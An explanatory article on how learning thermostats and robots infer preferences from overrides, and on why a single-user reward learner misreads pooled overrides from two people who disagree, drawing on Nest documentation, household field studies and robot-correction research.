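# Learning preferences from overrides when users override each other

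## What an override is and how machines learn from one

Many machines adapt to the people who use them, and much of what they learn comes from overrides. An override is a person's manual change to what the machine is doing, such as taking the wheel from a lane-keeping system, pushing a robot arm off its path or turning up the heating at home. Robotics papers usually call this a "correction" or "intervention". A program can treat each override as a sign of what the person would have preferred and adjust the machine's behaviour to match. This inference is fairly safe with a single user. When several people share the machine, an override may be a response to something another person did earlier, in which case it also depends on who was in the room, who persisted and who could get their way.

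The shared thermostat is a convenient case for studying this because field data are plentiful and users disagree about a single number, the temperature setting.

### Setpoints, schedules and holds

A thermostat switches heating or cooling on and off to keep a room near its setpoint, the temperature someone has chosen. A schedule is the series of setpoints it follows through the day when nobody intervenes, for instance 20 °C from six in the morning and 17 °C from ten at night. After an override, the new setting lasts for a period called the hold, and then the schedule resumes.

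Manufacturers end holds in different ways. Honeywell Home's *What is temporary hold?* distinguishes a temporary hold, which lasts until the next scheduled change, from a permanent one, which lasts indefinitely. Google uses the word only for a particular feature on two of its thermostats. Under Google's *Hold the temperature on your thermostat*, a person can hold most settings for up to 24 hours, and anyone who wants a different temperature in that time has to end the hold first. For reading a log, it is more useful to define a hold broadly, as any period for which an override lasts.

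The length of a hold affects the number of overrides. Suppose the schedule has 21.5 °C all evening and someone wants 20 °C for six hours. If a hold lapses after two hours, that person has to turn the dial three times. If it lasts until the next scheduled change, once may be enough. Designers can therefore shorten holds to collect more overrides. *Automated control-schedule acquisition within an intelligent controller* (Matsuoka, Lee and colleagues, 2014), a patent that belongs to the thermostat maker Nest Labs, describes an optional two-hour limit during early learning, intended to make people enter more settings. So a large number of overrides can come from either a strong preference or a short hold.

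### From behaviour to a reward function

Reward learning is the general method for inferring what people want from what they do. A program called the learner observes people's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. The learner then changes the machine to match what it has inferred.

A learning thermostat might start with a set of candidate reward functions, one for each temperature that could be a person's favourite. Each function peaks at that temperature and falls on either side. Suppose someone then overrides the setting from 21.5 °C to 20 °C. A person whose favourite is 20 °C would quite likely do that, but a person whose favourite is 23 °C hardly ever would, since it takes the room further from what they want. The thermostat therefore raises the probability it assigns to 20 °C,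 lowers the probability it assigns to 23 °C, and repeats the step for the next override. Because people make mistakes and change their minds, researchers usually assume noisy-rational choice, which means that people pick better options more often than worse ones, with a probability that rises exponentially in the option's value. On that assumption, one stray setting of 25 °C does not make the estimate badly wrong.

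A reward function describes both a person's favourite settings and how much the person minds missing them by a degree or two, which matters in a household that has to settle on one temperature. To infer this from an override, the learner has to assume what options the person was choosing between. The calculation above assumes the options were room temperatures and ignores how anyone else might react. If the person turned the dial to 20 °C expecting a housemate to turn it back up within the hour, that assumption is wrong, and more data of the same kind will not correct it.

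Consumer thermostats use simpler rules, as far as their makers have described them, and produce a schedule rather than the score that reward learning would produce, but they share the same premise. *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), a Nest Labs white paper on a redesign of its learning software, explains that the company treated every interaction as the user communicating a preference for a particular temperature at a particular time and day, and a lack of interaction as satisfaction with the current temperature.

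### How a learning thermostat builds a schedule

Nest Labs released its first learning thermostat in October 2011. Yang and Newman, in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (2013), reported that the device took about a week to generate an initial schedule and then kept revising it as people adjusted the temperature. They also noted that the manufacturer gave no details of the algorithm. Nest Labs' *Nest Learning Thermostat Efficiency Simulation* (2012) described the thermostat as learning "a user's preferred temperature" from manual selections. The phrase refers to a single user, probably just out of habit, though this fits the way the thermostat learned.

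The patent is far more detailed. It covers several possible designs and is no proof of what Nest Labs actually sold, but one thermostat version is specific enough to follow through a day:

1. The thermostat carries out each entry and records it, keeping turns of the dial apart from edits to the schedule.
2. Around midnight it groups entries that lie less than 30 minutes apart and replaces each group with one setpoint. That setpoint normally takes the time of the earliest entry and the temperature of the last one. In the patent's example someone chooses 76 °F (about 24 °C) at 7:30 and 72 °F (about 22 °C) some minutes later, and the result is 72 °F at 7:30.
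3. It copies the setpoints that came from dial turns onto similar days. A Tuesday's changes go onto every weekday.
4. It lays these over the existing schedule and thins out the result, for instance by deleting a setpoint within 1 °F of the one before it.
5. The next day runs on the new schedule, and the process repeats.

This phase of rapid learning lasts at least two days and continues until people have made entries in ten separate one-hour intervals. After that, the thermostat copies a dial turn to other days only if the turn resembles one made the day before or on the same day a week earlier.

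The grouping rule in step 2 is sensible for one person who overshoots and then corrects, but it gives an odd result when two people disagree. If one person chooses 20 °C at seven o'clock and the other chooses 23 °C at twenty past, the schedule gets 23 °C from seven o'clock, and the first person's choice is lost. In another version that Matsuoka and colleagues describe, a group of entries with as many increases as decreases shows no clear intent, so the controller adds no setpoint and the same disagreement would leave the schedule unchanged. The patent mentions the comfort preferences of "one or more users", but neither rule depends on who made an entry.

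Google's older Nest thermostats (the Nest Learning Thermostat up to the third generation, and the Nest Thermostat E) follow the same two-phase pattern, which Google calls Auto-Schedule. According to Google's current guide, *How Nest thermostats learn*, the thermostat adds the temperatures people choose on the first day to the schedule it is building, and settles on a schedule after about a week. After that, it needs a pattern of at least two similar changes before it alters the schedule. Similar changes on Monday and Tuesday alter all five weekdays, changes on two consecutive Mondays alter every Monday, and changes on Saturday and Sunday alter the weekend. Similar changes on a Friday and a Saturday alter all seven days.

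Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule* describes two further rules that matter when more than one person uses the thermostat. First, Auto-Schedule uses only temperatures that a person has set at least once. Nest Labs adopted this rule after early trials, in which users disliked being given a temperature they had never chosen. If the people in a household only ever enter 20 °C and 23 °C, Auto-Schedule can learn either temperature but never a compromise between them. Second, Auto-Schedule does not alter changes that a person makes directly to the schedule, so editing the schedule has a more lasting effect than turning the dial, however often someone turns it.

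On the fourth-generation Nest Learning Thermostat, released in 2024, the equivalent feature is Smart Schedule. Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)* lists three modes: Automatic, Suggestions and Off. In Automatic, the thermostat learns from adjustments, changes the schedule and then notifies the user. In Suggestions, it proposes each change and waits for someone to accept or reject it. A learned change can shift the time of a scheduled event, add an event or update a preset, which is a named temperature such as "Comfort". Google's *Temperature schedules for the Nest thermostat* explains that an edit to a preset applies everywhere the schedule uses it, so a single update may change the temperature at many hours of the week. People can also erase what the thermostat has learned, which Google recommends when a routine changes significantly.

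The plain Nest Thermostat lacks Auto-Schedule, the learning feature, and offers energy-saving suggestions instead, according to Google's *Change the temperature to update the thermostat schedule*. In November, *Google Home app will show estimated Nest Thermostat energy savings next month* (Schenck, 2026) reported recent thermostat upgrades, which are mostly to sensors, displays and savings estimates rather than to the learning itself.

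### What a log holds and what it lacks

A log usually records the time of each override, the old setting and the new setting, but not who made the change, why, or who else was there. A log without names is a pooled log, and most of the difficulty of learning from a shared machine comes from the missing names.

Yang and Newman pointed out that the part of the first Nest thermostats that learned preferences could detect only changes to the controls. It took no account of which household members or guests were present, and it gave people no convenient way to mark a change as a one-off, which some of the users they interviewed found frustrating. A phone app could in principle help identify who made a change, since a phone tends to belong to one person, but Google gives a change from the app the same effect on the schedule as a turn of the dial.

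Without the "why", we can't tell whether a person was overriding the machine or another person's setting, which is the most important distinction here. Suppose someone comes home, finds the room at the scheduled 21.5 °C, and turns it down to 20 °C. That override is decent evidence that they prefer 20 °C to 21.5 °C. Now suppose somebody else has just turned the heating up to 23 °C, and the same person turns it down to 20 °C. The new setting is the same, but this override is evidence that they prefer 20 °C to 23 °C, that they were at home to notice, and that they felt able to undo what somebody else had done. An override that undoes another person's recent override is a reversal, and a run of overrides in which people undo or pre-empt one another's settings is a contest.

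The old setting helps a little. A change from 23 °C when the schedule has 21.5 °C must follow an earlier override, but the same person might have made both changes. A change from the scheduled 21.5 °C might be made in anticipation of a housemate who is due home in half an hour and always turns the heating up.

Nest Labs was aware of one version of this problem, that a setting depends partly on what the person is reacting to. Its early trials had found that people who began with a ready-made schedule tended to over-adjust in response to it. To compare its old and new learning software in simulation, the company used records from thermostats whose owners had switched Auto-Schedule off soon after installation, reasoning that their changes better reflected actual preference and were less likely to be responses to a learned schedule. But people also react to each other's settings, and switching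 off the learning does not remove that influence from the data.

### Ana and Ben

Ana and Ben share a home with one thermostat. Each has an ideal, the setpoint they would choose if nobody else were affected. Ana's is 20 °C and Ben's is 23 °C. Each also has a comfort band, the range within 1 °C of their ideal where they do not want to change the setpoint. Ana is therefore comfortable from 19 to 21 °C and Ben from 22 to 24 °C. The bands do not overlap, so no setpoint is comfortable for both.

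The schedule is set to 21.5 °C and resumes after each hold. That is the midpoint between the two ideals and half a degree outside both comfort bands, so Ana and Ben each have a mild reason to change it. Once one of them switches to their own ideal, the other has a much stronger reason to override, because Ana's 20 °C is two degrees below the bottom of Ben's band and Ben's 23 °C is two degrees above the top of Ana's.

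A two-week log contains 16 overrides, 12 to about 20 °C and 4 to about 23 °C, with no names. A reader of the last two paragraphs will guess that Ana made the 12 and Ben the 4, but the learner lacks that background and has no data showing that two people live there. One person who likes a cool house most of the time and a warm one after a bath could produce the same counts.

Even with the names filled in, the imbalance has several possible explanations. Ana may mind the temperature more than Ben does. She may work from home and so be there to change it on more days, or she may be renewing the same short hold several times an evening. Ben may be happy enough in a jumper, or he may have stopped trying because Ana turns it back down every time and has more say in what the household does. These explanations call for different settings, but whichever is true, the learner has only the same sixteen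 entries to use in choosing a setting and drawing conclusions about either person.

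## What field studies found where people share a thermostat

Logs from shared thermostats record changes in settings but not the reasons for them, while interviews, diaries and surveys give reasons but seldom exact settings. Researchers have mostly collected the two kinds of evidence in different buildings, so they can rarely check a household's account of an argument against its log.

### How often people override

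The most detailed count of overrides in homes comes from two randomised trials in California. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) studied 1,385 households. They offered a random selection of about half the households a free, professionally installed Honeywell smart thermostat, while the rest kept their existing thermostats. People programmed the new device's schedule themselves and could override it at the wall or through an app.

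The researchers had a log of nearly four million events from 372 of the homes with the new device, mostly in Northern California, between July 2012 and January 2013. People overrode the schedule about 1.7 times a day on average, compared with about 3.7 scheduled changes. They generally chose a warmer setting than the schedule when heating and a cooler one when cooling. Ana and Ben, with 16 overrides in two weeks, would be somewhat below that average number of overrides.

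The trials were mainly meant to measure energy use, and they showed no clear saving. The researchers estimated that the new thermostats cut electricity use by 0.09% and raised gas use by 1.7%, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% and 4.0%. Brandon and colleagues attribute the shortfall to how people used the devices, including their overrides. In the Northern California trial, the tenth of homes with the most overrides used about 0.45 therms more gas a day than the control group's average of 1.42. The researchers caution against treating this difference as an effect of the overrides, because households' own behavior determined which group they fell into. A home where people keep overriding each other might well end up in that top tenth, but so might a home where one person feels the cold.

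The trials can't show who overrode whom, because Brandon and colleagues did not observe who in a household used the thermostat or the app, or how many people did. They had to infer from the timing of each change whether it was an override or part of the schedule. They also compared each override with the scheduled setpoint, not with the setting immediately before it. If Ana turns the thermostat down to 20 °C and Ben then turns it up to 23 °C, Ben's change counts as 1.5 °C above the scheduled 21.5 °C, just as it would if Ana had changed nothing. The original log has exact times, so an analyst could see that the second change undid the first, but not that two people were involved.

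Frequent overrides can come from an irregular schedule rather than disagreement. A small number of households in the trials scheduled about 55 °F (13 °C) from the morning, which in effect switched the heating off, and then overrode it at a different time each afternoon or evening. This pattern fits people who leave at a regular hour, come home at an irregular one, and override the schedule mainly when they arrive.

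The thermostat also asked whether to make a temporary change permanent, but only when the change used less energy than the schedule. In a heated home like Ana and Ben's, that question would follow Ana's overrides and never Ben's. Ana could make one evening's setting part of the schedule by answering yes, while Ben would have to edit the schedule.

Homes probably vary widely around the average of 1.7 a day. In *How users overriding smart thermostats affects energy performance*, an interview from ASHRAE, the professional society for heating and cooling engineers, researchers said they had hoped to predict overrides by finding thermostats that people overrode repeatedly under similar conditions. But the conditions varied a great deal, and most thermostats had few overrides to study.

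Use of the controls can be just as uneven in offices. *Genie* (Balaji, Koh and colleagues, 2016) reports a 21-month study of a five-floor university building. A web application, also called Genie, let 220 registered users control the temperature in their offices, alongside the ordinary wall thermostats. The researchers analysed 152 office zones, each a room or group of rooms controlled by one thermostat. In 81% of them, people used the controls fewer than five times a month, and only a few zones were very active.

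### How often people disagree

The highest figures for disagreement come from the weakest source, BC Hydro's *Thermostat wars* (2019), which reports two polls commissioned by British Columbia's electricity utility in the winter of 2018–19. More than four in ten couples admitted to arguing about the temperature at home. In the second poll, nearly 60% of respondents said they had changed the thermostat when their partner was not looking, more than half had waited for their partner to leave home before changing it, and about one in five had changed it purely to annoy their partner.

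The polls are reasonable evidence that some people secretly adjust the thermostat, but poor evidence of how many do. The report, which also serves as publicity for the utility's energy-saving advice, gives no sample sizes or question wording. It also doesn't make clear whom each percentage describes. In one passage, one in ten people aged 18 to 39 and 1% of those over 60 admit to changing the thermostat behind a partner's back. Those figures can't be reconciled with nearly 60% overall unless the percentages describe different groups. The one in five may refer only to people who already fight over the thermostat.

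Apthorpe, Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2022), in *You, Me, and IoT*, documented their methods much better but asked about connected devices in general. They interviewed 13 people and then surveyed 508 in the United States, all of whom lived with someone else and had at least one internet-connected device at home. In the survey, 23% said such devices had caused disagreements in the household, and 12% agreed with a more specific statement that there had been disagreements over who should control the devices. Nearly half (49%) said the devices had improved their relationships.

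Only 13% of the respondents had a smart thermostat, whereas 75% had a games console and 64% a smart TV, so most of these disputes were probably not about thermostats. A few people did describe arguments over thermostats, typically between spouses or partners. Another respondent said the household no longer argued about the temperature because the thermostat set it automatically. Apthorpe and colleagues note that people who buy and keep connected devices may feel more positive about them than people who avoid them or give them up.

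In diary studies, people report on one day at a time, and the figures are much lower. For *Thermostat wars?* (2019), Sintov, White and Walpole went door to door in Columbus, Ohio, in the autumn of 2017 and ended up with 112 participants, all of whom lived with at least one other person. Every night for two weeks, the researchers asked each participant whether anyone had adjusted the thermostat that day, who had done it and what they had changed. They also asked about any discussion of how warm or cool the house was. The researchers give their sample as 1,568 household-days, which counts every possible day, and participants answered on 1,413 of them.

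Two coders read the answers and classified the discussions as agreements if people shared a view throughout, compromises if they disagreed at first but agreed by the end, and conflicts if they disagreed from start to finish. Participants mentioned some discussion on 243 days, but many of these mentions were too vague to classify.

They reported a conflict on 31 days, about 2% of the days they answered for. At that rate, a household would have about eight such days a year, which is roughly consistent with surveys in which a large minority say they argue. The yearly figure is rough because the study covered a single season, when Ohio was getting colder.

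### What happens to the thermostat when people disagree

Sintov and colleagues found fewer thermostat changes when people argued about the temperature and more on days when they agreed. They had predicted the opposite in both cases.

| Type of discussion | Days reported | Odds of an adjustment that day, compared with a similar day without such a discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 55 | 2.6 times as high |
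| Compromise | 58 | 2.3 times as high |
| Conflict | 31 | 0.26 times as high |

The odds are the probability of an adjustment divided by the probability of none. The odds ratios in the table are the exponentials of the study's published regression coefficients (0.95 for agreement, 0.85 for compromise and −1.36 for conflict). If a similar day had an even chance of an adjustment, an agreement would raise that chance to about 72%, a compromise would raise it to about 70%, and a conflict would lower it to about 20%. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% range for the conflict odds ratio runs from about 0.09 to 0.70, and the ranges for agreement and compromise start just above 1.

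"Similar" here includes whether anyone in the home felt too hot or too cold. In the conflict model, discomfort on its own multiplied the odds of an adjustment by about 17, and it also strongly predicted conflict. Multiplying the effects of discomfort and conflict gives a day with both about four times the odds of an adjustment as a day with neither. In a log, a day with a conflict is therefore more likely to show a change than an uneventful day, but less likely than other days when someone is uncomfortable.

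One explanation is that disagreements often end in stalemate, so the person who wants a change doesn't get it. Sintov and colleagues suggest that people may adjust the thermostat to keep the household happy, which would explain why adjustments go with agreement. The coding could also account for some of the pattern. If one person asked for more heat and the other refused, the diary entry would be easy to classify as a conflict, on a day with no adjustment. If the other person had given in and turned the heating up, the same argument could have counted as a compromise. The diaries also don't establish whether the adjustment or the discussion came first. An adjustment that somebody disliked may have started the discussion.

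The measure of adjustment is also crude. The nightly question asked who had made each change, but the analysis uses only whether there was any change that day. Many participants left out the direction, so the researchers could not use it. A day when two people turned the thermostat up and down six times counts the same as a day with one change, so the study doesn't count reversals.

The sample was fairly small and unusual. The adjustment results come from 1,040 entries by 82 participants, because the method excludes anyone who reported an adjustment every day or never. Of all 112 participants, 93% had at least a bachelor's degree and 79% had household incomes above $100,000. Sintov and colleagues tried but failed to recruit pairs from the same household, so one person reported for each home.

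The best example of a conflict that clearly reached the thermostat comes from a shared office. In the wall-thermostat data from the Genie building, Balaji and colleagues noticed that one zone had an abnormally high number of setting changes. Two people who shared an office there wanted different temperatures and changed the setting several times a day. The researchers give no further detail, so we don't know whose setting usually prevailed, how long the conflict lasted, or whether the two ever resolved it.

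Balaji and colleagues focused on individual offices and gave users no control over lobbies and conference rooms, because they expected conflicts there. Where several offices shared a thermostat, Genie listed the other rooms, encouraged users to be considerate, and suggested that they resolve any conflict offline. The log may therefore not show every disagreement in the building, because one settled in person leaves at most one recorded change.

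A log can also show many changes when users aren't overriding each other. Some wall thermostats in the building registered changes that nobody had made, often in the middle of the night, and another registered an impossible jump of 12 °F. The researchers found these by manually inspecting the data and excluded them. Some people with a Genie account also used both controls because they did not understand how the two interacted, so they could make two changes when they wanted only one.

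The log records secret adjustments like those in the BC Hydro polls, but they look like ordinary changes. If Ben waits for Ana to go out before choosing 23 °C, the log has one change from the scheduled 21.5 °C. If the hold ends before she returns, she has nothing to undo, so the log contains no reversal. An adjustment that someone makes purely to annoy a partner is worse for a learner, because nobody in the house may actually like the chosen temperature.

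### Who makes the change, and for whom

Recording who made each override would not always identify who wanted it. In 2012, Yang and Newman studied the first Nest thermostats by interviewing 23 people in 19 households, ten of which also kept a diary for three weeks. One interviewee, a software designer in California, had a pregnant daughter visiting who disliked hot weather, so the family turned the temperature down for her. A log that recorded the change under his name would have attributed her preference to him. The thermostat learned the cooler setting as a daily routine. He had been happy with the device six months earlier, but by then he felt he had lost control of it and was thinking of uninstalling it.

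Another participant, a professor with a partner and two children, instead set the schedule by hand so that the thermostat would not learn from his family. He thought they chose temperatures that were unnecessarily high or low and often forgot to adjust them before going out. The interviewers heard only his side. Under Google's current rules for older Nest models, manual schedule edits outlast any change made by turning the dial, which gives a person in his position an advantage over the rest of the family. The resulting schedule would look like the household's preference, although one member had written it partly to exclude the others' wishes.

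That kind of advantage may be common. In each household Yang and Newman identified a primary user, generally the person who had acquired and installed the thermostat, and 18 of the 19 were men. The researchers tried to balance the sample but had difficulty finding women who had initiated the purchase or considered themselves the main user. They interviewed a second person in only four homes. Primary users tended to learn the advanced features, while the others often used the Nest as they had used their old thermostat. The study therefore mostly describes shared thermostats from the perspective of the people in charge of them, who were also affluent and good with technology.

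A respondent in the survey by Apthorpe and colleagues disagreed with their wife about how to program their Nest at night. The wife liked 70 °F (21 °C), which the respondent found too cold. The thermostat used only the wife's phone to decide when to enter its energy-saving mode, so when she was out and the respondent was at home, the respondent had to cancel that mode and set the temperature by hand. In a log, this would look like someone waiting for a partner to leave before changing the temperature, when the actual reason was how the thermostat detected whether anyone was home.

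The Ohio diaries offer indirect evidence that men and women may differ in how often they get the temperature they want. Women reported feeling too hot or too cold themselves on an average of 0.77 days in the fortnight, and men on 0.21. On a given day, women's odds of reporting an agreement were about a quarter of men's, and their odds of reporting a compromise were about 60% of men's. Their odds of reporting a conflict were about 1.3 times men's, but this difference was only marginally significant.

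Sintov and colleagues suggest that other people may give in more readily to men. Ohio State University's news story about the study, *First look at thermostat wars suggests women may be losing these battles* (Caldwell, 2019), leads with this interpretation. The BC Hydro polls offer limited support for it, since both men and women said that men were more likely to win.

But the 112 diarists came from 112 different homes, so the study never compares a man's and a woman's account of the same discussion. Sintov and colleagues acknowledge that women may be more likely to report a disagreement, or to describe as a conflict what a man would call a compromise. The diaries also don't record who raised the subject. The difference in discomfort is easier to interpret. It is consistent with homes that run cooler than many women would like, but it doesn't show that anyone overruled them.

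### What the studies establish together

People do compete over shared thermostats, and at least one contest was intense enough to stand out among 152 office zones. Many disagreements don't show up in the log, either because people hold back from touching the thermostat or because they make only one change, which looks like any other. None of these researchers published a count of reversals, so we still don't know what share of ordinary overrides belongs to a contest.

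Measuring that share would require a large log and reliable knowledge of who made each change. Genie met these requirements in part. People used it through personal accounts, and someone checked by hand that each had physical access to the rooms they asked to control. However, its logs were available for only 122 of the 220 users and 13 of the 21 months. Wall thermostats, which people could adjust without an account, made up 73% of all activity. The two people who fought over their office did so at least partly on the wall thermostat, so the building's clearest conflict is largely missing from the records that identify users.

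Much larger logs exist. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?* (Méndez, Meier and colleagues, 2026) used data from Ecobee thermostats in California from 2017 to 2025 to study how people schedule their thermostats. But there does not seem to be a large public log with verified identities for the people making changes, although a manufacturer could hold one privately. A smaller study could still help. Sintov and colleagues recommend recruiting several members of each household and recording who starts each conversation. If researchers also collected thermostat logs from the same homes, they could see which disagreements led to a change in the setting and who made each change.

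## What a learner that assumes one user concludes from two

Most methods for learning from overrides assume that one person is correcting one machine. They still produce an answer when two people made the overrides, because the calculation doesn't depend on who made them. For Ana and Ben's log, the answer is a precise temperature that depends heavily on how often each of them adjusted the thermostat.

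### Three readings of an override

Suppose the log contains a change from the scheduled 21.5 °C to 20 °C. A learner could infer that 20 °C is the person's ideal temperature, that the person simply prefers 20 °C to 21.5 °C, or that 21.5 °C had become bad enough to be worth changing. Each interpretation gives a formula for the probability of the override, and the learner looks for the ideal temperature that makes the recorded overrides most probable.

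The simplest reading treats the override as a demonstration of the ideal, give or take some error. Write u(s) for the utility of a setting s, meaning how much the person wants it, and θ for the ideal. A convenient choice is u(s) = −(s − θ)², which is zero at the ideal and falls faster the further away the setting is. Noisy-rational choice then gives

P(s, given θ) ∝ exp(−β(s − θ)²)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β measures how consistently the person chooses what they prefer. At β = 0 every setting is equally likely, and as β grows, settings far from the ideal become rarer. The formula describes a bell curve centred on the ideal, so the best estimate from several overrides is their average.

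The comparison reading assumes less. The person preferred the new setting to the old one, and the new one need not be ideal. To get the formula, apply noisy-rational choice to just two options. Each option has a weight that rises exponentially with its utility, and the probability of choosing the new setting is its share of the total:

P(new over old) = exp(β u(new)) / (exp(β u(new)) + exp(β u(old)))

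Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β u(new)) leaves

P(new over old) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(new) − u(old))))

so only the difference in utility matters. If the two settings are equally good, the probability is one half. Rearranging the formula shows that the natural logarithm of the odds equals β times the difference in utility, which lets a learner turn choice frequencies into utility gaps. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reaches the same formula from a different starting point, by assuming that people always pick what looks best to them but perceive each option's utility with a random error (drawn from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve).

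With the utility function above, a person prefers whichever setting is closer to their ideal. Moving from 21.5 °C to 20 °C is therefore evidence that the ideal is below 20.75 °C, the halfway point. Moving from a housemate's 23 °C to 20 °C is a bigger change, but it is evidence only that the ideal is below 21.5 °C, which is a looser limit.

The threshold reading is about when people act. Someone puts up with a setting until the loss from it exceeds some limit c, which includes the effort of getting up to change it:

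P(act, given old) = Φ(u(θ) − u(old) − c)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the loss is exactly c. Ana's and Ben's comfort bands are thresholds of this kind, so an override from 21.5 °C is evidence that the person's ideal is more than 1 °C away, below 20.5 °C if they turn the temperature down or above 22.5 °C if they turn it up.

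### What corrections of robots reveal

These readings come mostly from research on robots. Bajcsy and colleagues (2017) treated a person's pushes on a robot arm as evidence of a reward function and updated the robot's estimate of it during the task. Jeon and colleagues (2020) showed that demonstrations, comparisons and corrections can all be modeled as noisy-rational choices, each made from its own set of options.

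Much of this work treats successive corrections as independent and multiplies their probabilities to get the probability of the series. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can go wrong with one person. Two robot arms are carrying a bag of groceries, and the person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm away from an obstacle moves it closer to the other arm, and a robot that considers this push alone learns that the person wants the bag squeezed. The paper's method scores the whole series of corrections together, but it still assumes that one person made them. The dependence can be much stronger between two people, since Ana may make her third override of an evening only because Ben has just made his second.

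A single correction also changes several things. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of someone dragging a robot arm away from a laptop, which also moves the arm away from the table edge and lengthens its path. A learner can fit the correction perfectly and still learn the wrong reason for it. In a shared home, turning the thermostat from 23 °C to 20 °C cools the room, uses less energy and undoes what the other person did, and any of these could be the reason.

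The threshold formula is adapted from *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025). In that version, a person has to decide whether to intervene before seeing the robot's action, so they compare the action they would take with the one they expect from the robot. They intervene if their own action seems better by more than c, the effort of intervening. If they leave the robot alone, the method treats this as a sign that its behaviour was good enough, an inference that is much riskier in a shared home. In four simulated tasks, robots trained this way on 15 episodes did at least as well as robots trained with existing methods. But the simulated people followed MILE's own rule for when to intervene, so the results don't show that real people follow it.

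Research on real people suggests the rule is too simple. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used data from 120 people who watched a robot arm put blocks into matching holes and could step in at any time. A model with seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal, predicted interventions better than a model with only a score for the motion's efficiency. The history of the motion mattered as well as its current state, and many people waited until the robot had almost finished.

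Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, then used 876 of these corrections to study separately what a learner can infer from how people correct a robot and from when they correct it. To learn from how people correct, they assumed only that the person preferred the corrected motion to the one it replaced. To learn from when people correct, they assumed that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until they stepped in.

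The "how" model was better at inferring where the person wanted the block to go, and the "when" model was better at predicting how soon they would intervene. In the tests used to choose between versions of each model, the best "how" model missed the time of the intervention by 1.12 seconds on average, and the best "when" model missed it by 0.94. A model that combined the two did well at both tasks and outperformed a version of MILE adapted for the comparison.

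The models also worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. This is encouraging for a robot that meets a new user, but we can infer little from it about Ana and Ben, because the experimenters gave everyone the same task and the participants had no conflicting wishes for the models to confuse.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence against treating corrections as demonstrations. They recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, and trained an expert program on each task to judge the corrections. On average, a correcting action implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the expert's action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary human demonstrations. About 30% of the stretches under human control took the robot further from the goal.

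Even the more modest comparison reading was often wrong in that study. The expert program estimated that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. This may be an underestimate if some people were pursuing a different but workable approach. They were also steering the arm with a 3D mouse, which takes skill. Setting a thermostat to 20 °C doesn't, so clumsiness should matter less there, although people can still misunderstand how the heating works.

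The finding about timing probably transfers better. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress, rather than in response to one bad action. A model based on recent progress caught 61% of interventions in held-out data, compared with 45% for a model based on the quality of the current action. But only 17.5% of the moments the progress model flagged were actual interventions, so much of the timing remained unexplained. Similarly, a person may adjust a thermostat because the room has been cold for an hour, and a formula based only on the current setting leaves this out.

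### What the learner makes of Ana and Ben

Applied to the log of 12 overrides to 20 °C and 4 to 23 °C, the demonstration reading gives an average of

(12 × 20 + 4 × 23) / 16 = 20.75 °C

with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1.30 °C. The learner's picture is of one slightly erratic person who wants 20.75 °C and often misses. Nobody in the log ever chose a temperature close to 20.75 °C, and nobody in the house has it as an ideal. It is inside Ana's comfort band and 1.25 °C below the bottom of Ben's.

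The comparison reading is simplest if each override counts as a vote between cooler (20 °C) and warmer (23 °C). Cooler wins by 12 votes to 4, or 3 to 1. With β set to 1, the utility gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. If one person had made all 16 overrides, this would mean they moderately preferred 20 °C but chose 23 °C one time in four. But two people made them, each with a consistent preference, and the 3 is the ratio of their override counts. If Ana had made 6 overrides instead of 12, perhaps because she was away for a week, the gap would fall to ln 1.5, or about 0.41, even though her preference had not changed.

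The threshold reading comes closest to exposing the problem. If every change started from the scheduled 21.5 °C and the learner is given the width of the comfort bands, 12 overrides imply an ideal below 20.5 °C and 4 imply one above 22.5 °C, so no single ideal fits both. But the formula allows for noise, so a learner that assumes one user can attribute the contradiction to error. If it also has to estimate the limit c, it may infer that the user acts on the slightest discomfort.

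Each person's weight in the average is their share of the overrides. The table shows the result for different splits of the same 16 overrides.

| Overrides by Ana | Overrides by Ben | Pooled average | Who is comfortable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 20.75 °C | Ana |
| 10 | 6 | 21.1 °C | Neither |
| 8 | 8 | 21.5 °C | Neither |
| 4 | 12 | 22.25 °C | Ben |

If Ana and Ben override equally often, the learner arrives at 21.5 °C, the scheduled temperature that both have been overriding. The average is outside both comfort bands whenever each person makes more than a third of the overrides. If Ana makes 12 overrides, Ben has to make 24 before the average reaches the bottom of his band. When such a learner sets the temperature, each person's influence depends on how often they override it, and people who are home more have more chances to do so.

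More data only makes the learner more confident in a temperature that is neither person's ideal. The usual standard error of the average, which measures its random uncertainty, is the spread divided by the square root of the number of overrides. For 16 overrides it is 1.30 / 4, or about 0.32 °C, and the usual 95% range is roughly 20.1 to 21.4 °C. If the same pattern continues for 20 weeks, the log has 160 overrides and the range narrows to about 20.55 to 20.95 °C. If people are reacting to each other, even this range is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the overrides are independent.

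### Discounting what the model can't explain

A learner could try to detect when its assumptions don't fit. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way for robots to do this. In its example, a robot carrying a cup has a concept of the cup's distance from the table but not of keeping the cup upright. When a person twists the cup straight, an ordinary learner interprets the push as a correction to the distance, the only concept it has, and changes the wrong behaviour.

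Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β along with the person's goals, instead of fixing it in advance. The estimate is high if some goal explains the correction well and low if none does. When it is low, the robot can ask for clarification or ignore the correction. They call this estimate the robot's situational confidence.
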